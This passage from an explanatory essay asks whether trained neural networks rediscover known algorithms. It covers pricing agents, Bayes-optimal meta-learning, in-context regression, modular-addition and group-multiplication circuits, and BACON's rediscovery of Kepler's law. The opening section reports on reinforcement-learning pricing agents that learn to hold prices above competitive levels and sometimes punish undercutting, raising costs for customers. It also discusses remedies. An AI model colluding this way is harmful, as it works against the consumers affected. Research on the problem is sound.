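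Two other results are more informative. Of the undercuts that were unprofitable over one period, 83% were still unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five periods. In one run that Frick examined closely, prices returned to a high level after a small undercut but settled near the Nash price after a large one. The return to high prices was inevitable in most of the Q-learning pairs, but here it depended on the size of the undercut. Finding the exact best response to these agents would be a harder test, but nobody has reported one yet.

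### High prices and threats are separate questions

Customers pay the same high price whether or not a threat sustains it. In the audit, the trained pairs still charged prices about two thirds of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, so the original finding of high prices stands. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had also adopted pricing algorithms. Such market data can reveal the harm but, as Calvano and colleagues note, typically cannot identify the mechanism behind it.

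High prices and punishment for undercutting can each occur without the other. Frick found that agents trained with PPO reached more than 80% of the possible profit gain in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally. In Normann and colleagues' laboratory experiment, people could let the win-stay lose-shift agent, which punishes undercutting, set their prices. By the last of five games, prices were lower than in a group without an agent, partly because participants overrode the agent's prices or undercut it.

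The right remedy depends on what keeps prices high. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, assume that punishment does. During training, they penalise an agent if it prices differently after a rival has cheated than after the rival has cooperated. This greatly reduced collusion, but their method also steers agents towards the competitive outcome, so its success does not prove that the threat of punishment had kept prices high.

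If high prices depend on habits that two agents have learned together, regulators could try to separate the agents, for example by requiring sellers to retrain them. The effect might not last. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their agents and let them keep learning, the new pairs settled on high prices again in less than a tenth of the original training time.

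## Trained predictors and bandit players that match Bayes-optimal rules

Repeated-game theory allows many pairs of pricing strategies, so nobody could predict which pair two Q-learning agents should settle on. Some simpler problems have a known best answer, and training should lead any capable network to it. A match is therefore unsurprising, but how the network produces the answer is still an open question.

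### The coin and the bandit

Meta-training means training a network on many small tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones. Suppose each task is a coin whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Before each toss, the network gives a probability of heads, and then it receives the result. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up. After 20 tosses it gets a new coin. Its weights stay fixed during those 20 tosses, so it must store what it learns about the coin in its memory, a list of numbers that it updates after every toss.

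After h heads in n tosses, the best prediction is

(h + 1)/(n + 2),

a formula known since Laplace. If we collect all the tasks that begin with the same n tosses, this is the share in which the next toss is heads, and the average penalty is smallest when the prediction equals that share. Two heads in three tosses give 3/5, whatever their order. An optimal predictor therefore needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails.

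The formula depends on the prior, the distribution the coins are drawn from. If most coins favour tails, with an average chance of heads of 1/6, the formula might become (h + 1)/(n + 6), and the same three tosses would give only 1/3. A rule is "Bayes-optimal" if it has the best average result for a given prior.

In a bandit problem, the agent also has to choose what to observe. It faces two slot machines with unknown payoffs and sees only the reward from the one it plays. Each turn, it must weigh playing the machine that has paid better so far against playing the other to learn more about it. The standard solution is to play the machine with the higher Gittins index. A machine's index is the fixed payment per turn that would be as attractive as playing it with the option to stop at any time. An untried machine has an index above its expected payoff, because the agent can continue after a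 good start and leave after a bad one. This rule is optimal if play never ends and later rewards count for less, and it closely approximates the optimal strategy over 20 turns.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, with ten networks for each task. The prediction tasks used coins, three-sided dice and two kinds of continuous measurement. The networks were LSTMs, a common type of network with a memory, which held 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits.

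By the end of training, the networks' predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal ones. In the bandit tasks, where several policies can be equally good, the researchers compared rewards instead of choices and again found hardly any difference. The ten networks behaved differently early in training and then converged. Networks that could see only the last few steps did much worse.

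The networks learned the solution without being given the formula or the index. But their agreement with it mostly reflects the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to risk and to their own ignorance, as people are, and these agents no longer follow the Bayes-optimal rule. The agreement is also weak evidence of what procedure the networks use. A network that stored the whole sequence of tosses and had learned a separate response to each possible sequence would make the same predictions as one that kept two counts.

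### Mapping one memory onto another

To compare procedures, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if some map φ from B's states to A's meets two conditions. First, whenever an input takes B from state s to state s′, the same input takes A from φ(s) to φ(s′). Second, A gives the same output from φ(s) as B gives from s.

The coin shows why this requires more than matching predictions. The best prediction is 1/2 after one head and one tail, and also after two of each. One more head should raise it to 3/5 in the first case but only to 4/7 in the second. Two systems can agree on both current predictions even if one stores only the prediction. A valid map has to distinguish the two situations and stay correct after every further toss.

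The researchers gave the network and the optimal agent the same inputs and recorded both memories. They reduced the network's memory to the two to four directions in which it varied most, the same number the optimal agent needs, and these captured 88% to 97% of the variation. They trained a small separate network to translate one system's states into the other's, and tested it on 500 new episodes. Finally, they put the translated state into the other system and checked its output, which meant intervening on the network when they translated the optimal agent's counts into its memory.

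The network's states translated almost perfectly into the optimal agent's, but when the optimal agent's states were translated into the network's, the network often gave the wrong output. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network's memory holds more than it needs. The optimal agent's state is a pair of counts, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state, but they may lead to two different states in the network. A map can send both of those states to the same pair of counts, but it can't send that pair back to both. Nothing in training rewards the network for discarding the order. If this explanation is right, the network isn't strongly equivalent to the optimal agent in Buller's sense, which requires states to correspond one to one.

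The direction that succeeded shows less than it seems to. If a network's predictions were optimal after every possible sequence, two sequences that led to the same network state would share all their later predictions, and so would have the same counts. A map from the network's states to the counts would therefore exist whatever procedure the network used. The experiment also shows that a small network can find this map in a few main directions of the memory. The direction that failed was the harder test, but another possible cause of the failure is that the researchers set the rest of the network's memory to its average values, which may have produced states that never occur in normal operation.

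In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks, which served as a null model, often translated about as accurately as those of trained networks. A large random network sends nearly every history to a different state, so the counts can be recovered even though the network doesn't use them. Accurate translation of states is therefore weak evidence that a network implements the Bayes-optimal rule unless the outputs also match.

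Mikulik and colleagues trained the networks on 20 steps but also ran them for 30, and the predictions stayed close to optimal. They did not try other priors. Such a test would be hard to interpret for coins, because a network that kept using (h + 1)/(n + 2) on coins that favour tails would predict badly while still following its rule. The new coins would also create hardly any unfamiliar situations, since every number of heads from 0 to 20 is equally likely under the uniform prior and training covered them all.

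### Regression from examples in a prompt

Problems with unbounded numbers allow a harsher test. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each task is a hidden list of weights w. The network receives a prompt of examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each y is the weighted sum w · x, and has to predict y for a new x. The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose "attention" layers combine information from different positions in the prompt. Its own weights stay fixed, so this is called in-context learning. The known strategy is least squares, which chooses the w that minimises

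Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)².

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a trained 16-layer transformer closely matched least squares and agreed much less well with alternatives such as averaging the nearest examples. With eight unknown weights and fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly. The transformer's predictions matched those of the smallest such vector, which is the Bayes-optimal choice when the prior is a bell curve centred on zero.

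When the researchers added noise to the examples, the optimal rule became ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors. The best λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. At every noise level they tried, this λ also gave the closest match to the transformer's predictions.

The algorithm that best described a transformer's predictions depended on its number of layers. Transformers with eight or more layers matched least squares, and those with two to four were closer to ridge regression. Those with a single layer were closest to one step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. That step moves an initial guess for w in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

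von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made a stronger case for a simpler network. If gradient descent starts from w = 0 and takes one step of size η on N examples, its prediction for a new input x is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

A layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the usual kind, can compute exactly this sum. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one and uses the results to weight the y values. The researchers wrote down weights that do this, then trained a layer from random weights, and it arrived at the same ones apart from a change of scale. Averaging the trained and handwritten weights left the error unchanged. When they enlarged the inputs, the layer's error rose just as the error of a single gradient step did. This is good evidence that the layer takes a gradient step rather than solving least squares fully,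 because full least squares would have made no error there.

Theory predicted this result too, since *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can do no better. The evidence is weaker for deeper networks, which outperformed plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched a five-layer network only with a modified version that had ten extra adjustable settings, and a rule with that much freedom can fit many networks. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) instead compares transformers to faster methods such as Newton's.

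### Language models trained on ordinary text

Researchers had trained all these networks on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that such experiments show what a transformer can do, not what a language model trained on ordinary text does. They tested Meta's language model LLaMA-7B on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic.

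Standard gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. But LLaMA's answers changed considerably with the order of the examples in the prompt, more than they did under versions of gradient descent that can depend on order. The researchers also trained the model's weights on the same examples by gradient descent, then compared its ten most likely next words or word fragments with the ten most likely when the examples were in the prompt. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt.

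Sensitivity to order rules out exact equivalence with standard gradient descent, but not a rough approximation to it. LLaMA might also run gradient descent on a small model encoded somewhere in its activations. Shen and colleagues tried two likely locations but could not search every possible one, so they left equivalence as an open hypothesis.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a problem with evidence reported by Dai and colleagues that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal values in much the same direction as gradient descent does. Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, both trained and untrained models averaged about 0.09 over five datasets. On a second measure, based on changes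 in attention, the trained models scored somewhat higher, at 0.22 against 0.15. Without the untrained models for comparison, the scores would have looked like weak support for gradient descent.

### Larger numbers and new directions

Even transformers trained on regression stop matching least squares when the problems differ from those in training. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer on 20-dimensional inputs restricted to a 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer failed on inputs that extended beyond that subspace, whereas least squares works equally well in any direction.

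In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers to fit polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. On straight lines, the average squared error was 0.000009 with coefficients in that range, 0.04 when the range was twice as wide, and 27 when it was ten times as wide. At the widest range, always predicting zero would give an error of about 44, while least squares would still be exact.

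These results are strong evidence against a general least-squares procedure, but the Bayes-optimal reading could still explain both. Hill and colleagues' transformer could not have learned to read the missing directions. In Naim and colleagues' experiment, coefficients above 1 were impossible under the training prior, so a predictor could be optimal for that prior without handling them.

That answer doesn't work for an experiment by Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They drew the unknown weights from a bell curve, which excludes no value, and gave the transformer 20 noiseless equations for five unknowns. The Bayes-optimal rule and least squares then both recover the weights exactly, however large they are. When the researchers made the weights ten times larger, the transformer's squared error grew by a factor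 of 100 million. The change in scale alone would have increased it by a factor of only 100.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether extra layers work like extra steps of gradient descent. If they did, the error should keep shrinking as the network gets deeper. It hardly changed between 32 and 64 layers, and stayed about a million times larger than the error gradient descent eventually reaches. They trace part of the problem to standard attention, which cannot multiply two numbers exactly. Networks built around multiplication came much closer to gradient descent's error after training on its individual steps, but this training taught them the algorithm, so they did not rediscover it.

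Naim and colleagues also found that the network's final step, which rescales its internal values, caps the size of its predictions. A network could therefore compute the right answer internally and fail to output it. To check this, they trained a transformer without the rescaling, but its error still grew sharply outside the training range. They also found that attention can concentrate on a few of the examples when the numbers are unfamiliar, so the network fails to use much of the information it needs.

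Some very small transformers may use another method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports one that mainly computes the least-squares formula directly, using a rescaling step inside the network to do the division. Another mechanism, which the paper does not identify, improves the fit. This network had more help than the others because its training targets were the least-squares answers themselves. The paper leaves inputs outside the training range for later work. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), gives a handwritten version of the direct formula for another type of attention.

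The claim that a single linear layer performs gradient descent is therefore about as well supported as any in this field. Least squares describes the predictions of ordinary transformers on familiar problems, but nobody has yet identified a standard algorithm that also describes their errors on unfamiliar ones.

### Human heuristics

People often use simpler rules than the Bayes-optimal one. Suppose you are choosing between two films. Film A has the better rating, while film B has a well-known director and an Oscar. With "one-reason" decision-making, you use only the most important attribute, the rating, and pick A. With "equal weighting", you count the attributes in favour of each film and pick B.

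In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) meta-trained a model on choices of this kind while limiting its computation. They did not build in either heuristic. When they gave the model the attributes' order of importance, it learned to decide by the top one. When they gave it only the information that each attribute counted in an option's favour, it learned to weight them all equally. Without either kind of information, it learned a separate weight for each attribute.

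The switch between strategies is better evidence than either match alone. A model with a fixed preference for simple rules might match one heuristic by chance, but it would not switch to the other when the information changed. Three experiments tested the model's prediction about people, and the vast majority of participants used a heuristic in the conditions where the model did. This supports the view that the heuristics make good use of limited computation. It does not show that people acquire them the way the model did, since the experiments compared choices, not how people had learned to make them.

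In an earlier study of two-armed bandits, *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) found that a family of networks with limited resources varied in ways that resembled the differences between individual people. This is weaker support than the film-style experiments provide, because a family of models can resemble many different players, whereas the later model specified which heuristic people should use in each condition.

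## Networks that learn modular addition and group multiplication

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With p numbers instead of 12, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For p = 113 there are 12,769 possible pairs of a and b, so researchers can run a small network on every pair, and they can also read all its weights. Regression problems have infinitely many possible inputs, so a test can always miss the ones where a network departs from the known rule. Modular addition should therefore be one of the easiest tasks for establishing which procedure a trained network uses.

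### Adding by angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. It first memorised the training sums and did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%, which it could not have reached by memorising the training sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

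The researchers concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. For some whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It combines the two inputs using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for the sine. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Each possible answer c then gets the score

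cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

When p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, the answer c = 1 gives a + b − c = 7. This is one full turn of the circle, so the score is cos 2π = 1. The answers 0 and 2 score 0.62, 3 and 6 score −0.22, and 4 and 5 score −0.90. The network picks 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the next-best answer, which scores 0.998. The network added the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency, and only the right answer scores 1 at all five.

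This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Interventions also supported it. Erasing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, the penalty that training minimises, while erasing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. The formula needs ten directions in the hidden layer's output, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten made the network perform worse than random guessing.

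### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both networks answered every sum correctly and placed the numbers on circles. The researchers gave the name "clock" to the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described. They concluded that the network with fixed attention used a different procedure, which they called the "pizza".

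The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the line depends only on the sum, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that the midpoint falls in. But the midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart. The score for c becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

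The extra factor is the same for every c, so the right answer still has the highest score. But the factor changes the size of that score, as these sums with p = 7, k = 1 and the answer 1 show.

| Sum | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues used this contrast to tell the procedures apart. Their "distance irrelevance" measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a share of its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza procedure. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

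A second measurement compared how the scores respond to small changes in the point for a and in the point for b. The responses should be identical if the network uses the pizza method, which depends only on the sum of the two points, but can differ if it uses the clock method, which multiplies their coordinates. The similarity between the responses, where 100% means they have the same direction, was 99.4% in the network with fixed attention and 33.4% in the other network.

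The researchers also removed all but one circle from each network. The network with fixed attention then failed at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

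That 75% could have looked like decent support if nobody had thought of the pizza algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that when artificial scores follow one of the formulas exactly, the other formula still explains 81% of the variance. The paper's networks looked like clocks on better tests. Their distance irrelevance was at least 0.976, and adding pizza terms to the clock formula improved the fit by about as much as it would for random noise.

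The procedure a network learned depended on the design of its attention. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied attention from fixed to ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching closer to the ordinary end. Many networks fitted neither label. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, had circles clean enough to count. The cut-off was strict, so some of the others may have used untidy versions of the same procedures, but the researchers also found numbers arranged along lines and more complicated curves.

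### Permutations and cosets

The whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under modular addition. In a group, combining any two members gives a member of the group, one member changes nothing (here 0), and every member has an inverse that undoes it. When combining three or more members in a row, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. The ways to rearrange a row of cards, called permutations, also form a group. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and the order usually matters. Three cards have six permutations. The 120 permutations of five cards form the group S5, and the 720 permutations of six cards form S6.

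A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. Among the six permutations of three cards, doing nothing and swapping the first two cards form a subgroup, because both leave the third card in place. Combining each of these with the same permutation gives a coset, a shifted copy of the subgroup. The six permutations form three cosets of two, grouped by where they send the third card. Combining in the opposite order groups them by which card ends up in third place.

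Cosets are useful because knowing part of each factor can be enough to work out part of the product. If one permutation moves the card in place 1 to place 2, and the next moves the card in place 2 to place 3, together they move the card in place 1 to place 3, wherever the other cards go.

### Representations or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks multiply group members by turning them into matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each member g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, as it is for c = ab. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the trigonometric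 algorithm is a special case of this one.

The main network for S5 used two irreducible representations, one that records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps and another made of 4 × 4 matrices. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. The researchers also recovered the product matrices from the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the 4 × 4 products from that layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Networks for six other groups showed similar signs, but the representations they used varied between runs.

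In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on S5 and S6 and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each permutation contributed one of only a few values to a neuron's input, with one value for each coset of some subgroup.

One type of neuron in a network trained on S5 helps determine whether the product moves a card from place 1 to place 5. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it sends the card in place 1. The second contributes the negative of one of these numbers, depending on which place it moves to place 5. The two contributions cancel exactly when the places match. The neuron outputs zero when the total is negative as well as when it is zero, so the network also needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Both neurons output zero only when the places match. Repeating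 the test for all 25 pairs of starting and finishing places identifies the product.

Across 228 networks, more than 99% of neurons concentrated on cosets to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the rest left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both contributions did no harm. The most distinctive test replaced the neurons' usual response with the absolute value of their input, which lets one neuron do the work of two. This reduced the loss from about 0.000002 to less than a trillionth. The coset account predicts this improvement, and Stander and colleagues saw no reason to expect it under the representation account.

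They also argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both accounts, and warned that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data". A network that counts the cosets shared by ab and c will produce scores that correlate with the traces, so the correlation is about equally likely under either account. They could not find the matrices in the network's lookup tables, or any matrix multiplication, except for the even-odd representation, where each matrix is a single number.

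It is also debatable how much of this anyone knew beforehand. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) describes the solutions in this line of research as already well known. The mathematics of representations and cosets was. But Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the algorithm they reported, and the pizza algorithm was also new, so "rediscovery" fits the mathematical structure better than the procedures.

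### Testing an explanation by proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both research teams had described real features of the same neurons. The permutations of three objects show how this is possible. Each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle, and so to a 2 × 2 matrix that rearranges the three corners. If a neuron computes one coordinate of a corner's new position, its output is a combination of matrix entries. That output depends only on where the corner lands, so it is constant on cosets, which here are the sets of permutations that send the corner to the same place. For S5, the corresponding shape has five corners in four dimensions.

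Suppose the inputs are a and b, and let M be the matrix of a⁻¹cb⁻¹. In Wu and colleagues' account, a set of neurons gives the answer c the score

−Σ (u · Mv) · max(0, w · (u − v)),

where u and v run over all pairs of corners and w is a fixed vector. For the right answer, M is the identity and leaves every corner in place. The product u · Mv is then largest when u and v are the same corner, but those terms vanish because u − v = 0. For a wrong answer, some of the largest products fall on terms that do not vanish, and they lower the score.

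This account explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues: S5 has two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and networks learn one of them much more often. The smallest suitable set of corners has five members for the one learned more often and ten for the other. A network needs a neuron for every pair, so it needs 25 neurons for the first representation and 100 for the second.

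Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into proofs about accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next highest in that network, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. In the idealised network the scores depend on a and b only through M, so the program can check the lead for all inputs by testing one. A useful explanation should let the program guarantee high accuracy in less time than trying every input. These are the averages for 100 networks trained on S5.

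| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account alone | 0% | not given |

The combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and almost nothing for about half, which produced the average of 50.4%. Inspection revealed specific departures from the account, such as missing pairs of corners, in 45 of the 100 networks. All the networks gave the right answers, so testing their answers would not have exposed these departures.

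The guarantee covers only the network's answers. The evidence for the account of its procedure is that an idealised network built from that account is close enough to the real one for the proof to work. A failed proof is weaker evidence, because the program may rely on needlessly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the explanation left open. The 0% result therefore shows either that the coset account is incomplete or that nobody has found a good way to turn it into a proof.

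Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and found effects in the same direction as Stander and colleagues had. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results supported it only weakly.

### Why networks learn representations

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved part of this account for every finite group. They analysed a two-layer network whose neurons square their input, trained on the complete multiplication table. From a random start, each neuron almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if the matrices are complex. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) had already analysed modular addition.

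The theorem also shows that a neuron's weights have the form of a fixed vector times ρ(g) times another fixed vector. Wu and colleagues had found the same form, but with the added condition that one of the vectors is a corner. The theorem does not establish that condition, so it supports their claims about representations more than their claims about cosets.

A network trained on the complete table still learns representations, even though there are no unseen products. The representations therefore appear partly because of how such networks train, much as TD-Gammon's first concepts did. For groups where order does not matter, He and colleagues showed that the representation that starts strongest in a neuron almost surely comes to dominate it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the choice of representations for groups in general as an open problem.

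The representation account may also extend beyond groups. Multiplication modulo a composite number is not a group, because some numbers have no inverse. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on this operation seems to use similar calculations separately in different parts of the multiplication table.

### When two procedures count as one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare the circuits to different implementations of breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting all the neighbours of one point before moving further out. The implementations can store the points in different ways and still perform the same search.

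McCracken and colleagues started from the Chinese remainder theorem. Dividing a number below 91 by 7 and by 13 leaves two remainders that together determine the number. If they are 3 and 10, the number is 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the only number below 91 in both cosets. This cannot work directly when the modulus p is prime, because there are no useful subgroups. They introduced "approximate cosets", which are runs of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different runs, and together they single out the answer.

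According to the paper, the researchers first expected networks to follow the exact theorem when p is composite. They loosened this hypothesis because often only one of a network's frequencies matched a true coset. The looser version is easy to satisfy, because any neuron whose input follows a wave around the circle is active on a run of neighbouring numbers. A neuron with a single frequency therefore produces approximate cosets almost automatically.

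McCracken and colleagues' other predictions are more informative. They predicted that about log p frequencies would be enough, and the number that networks learned did grow roughly in line with log p across many prime and composite values of p. With p = 66, networks also preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. But networks with one hidden layer and no trainable lookup table for the inputs learn about p/2 frequencies. The extension to all groups remains a conjecture. McCracken and colleagues ran experiments only on modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations.

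A second paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that clock and pizza networks use the same concrete procedure. The researchers downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the hidden neurons. In a true clock, the attention layer would already have added the angles, so the inputs for each frequency would form a circle. In both networks the inputs filled a disc, as the pizza's midpoints do. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the clock does not arise naturally.

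This is good evidence that attention does not complete the addition in these networks. It is compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores, because both kinds of network might begin by adding points, and the ordinary ones might then remove more of the dependence on a − b. It is also compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the hidden neurons' outputs contain the cosine and sine for a + b, since they measured those outputs one step later in the network.

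Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm depends on the level of description. If only the answers matter, they are the same as each other and as a memorised table of all the sums. Under McCracken and colleagues' scheme, the clock and the pizza are still one algorithm, but the table is not. At the level of the formulas, the clock and the pizza differ. When p = 7, the clock sends 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 to the same point, while the pizza sends them to points at different distances from the centre, so their states lack the one-to-one correspondence that strong equivalence requires.

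A more abstract description fits more networks but predicts less. The pizza formula, unlike the abstract scheme, predicts which sums the network will get wrong when only one circle is left. Anyone claiming that a network rediscovered an algorithm therefore needs to specify the level of abstraction, preferably before anyone looks at the network.

Networks with broader training may not follow even the abstract scheme when they do cyclic sums. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for plain arithmetic and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model handles months, weekdays and hours with its mechanism for ordinary base-10 addition, which training only on modular sums would not require.

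## The laws of planetary motion, from BACON to transformers

Researchers can test a network on every possible sum modulo 113, but a law of nature also covers planets that nobody has measured. For almost fifty years, researchers have used the laws of planetary motion to test systems for scientific discovery. The laws to be found have stayed much the same, but builders have given their systems different amounts of help, so readers can compare what each system found with what its builders supplied.

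According to Johannes Kepler's first law, published in 1609, each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two foci. His third law, published in 1619, relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to go round once. If D is measured in units of the Earth's distance and P in years, then

D³/P² = 1

for every planet. Isaac Newton later derived such laws from a force. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

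F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, and a body of mass m accelerates at a rate of F/m. For a circular orbit, the step from Kepler to Newton is short. A planet on a circle of radius D accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²D/P². Replacing P² with D³, as Kepler's third law allows, gives 4π²/D², which weakens with the square of the distance.

### BACON's ratios and products

BACON was a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed from the late 1970s. It followed rules that people had written, and only the laws came from the data. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes three rules for relating two columns of numbers. If one column rises as the other rises, the program calculates their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it calculates their product. If a column is nearly constant, the program proposes that it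 is always constant. The program treats the new columns like the original ones, so it can apply the rules again.

| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the Sun, D, rises with its period, P, so BACON calculates D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these to get D³/P². This product varies by less than 0.4%, although Jupiter's period is almost 50 times Mercury's, so BACON applies its third rule and proposes that D³/P² is constant.

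Someone has to decide how much a value can vary and still count as "nearly constant". If the program allowed deviations of only 0.1% from the average, it would reject Kepler's law on these figures. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a later version of the program found forms of several other laws in a similar way, including the ideal gas law.

With only these two columns, little is left to find. If the law has the form Dᵃ/Pᵇ, where a and b are whole numbers from 1 to 3, only seven different laws are possible, because some pairs of exponents give the same law. For example, D²/P² is constant whenever D/P is.

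### Who chose the columns?

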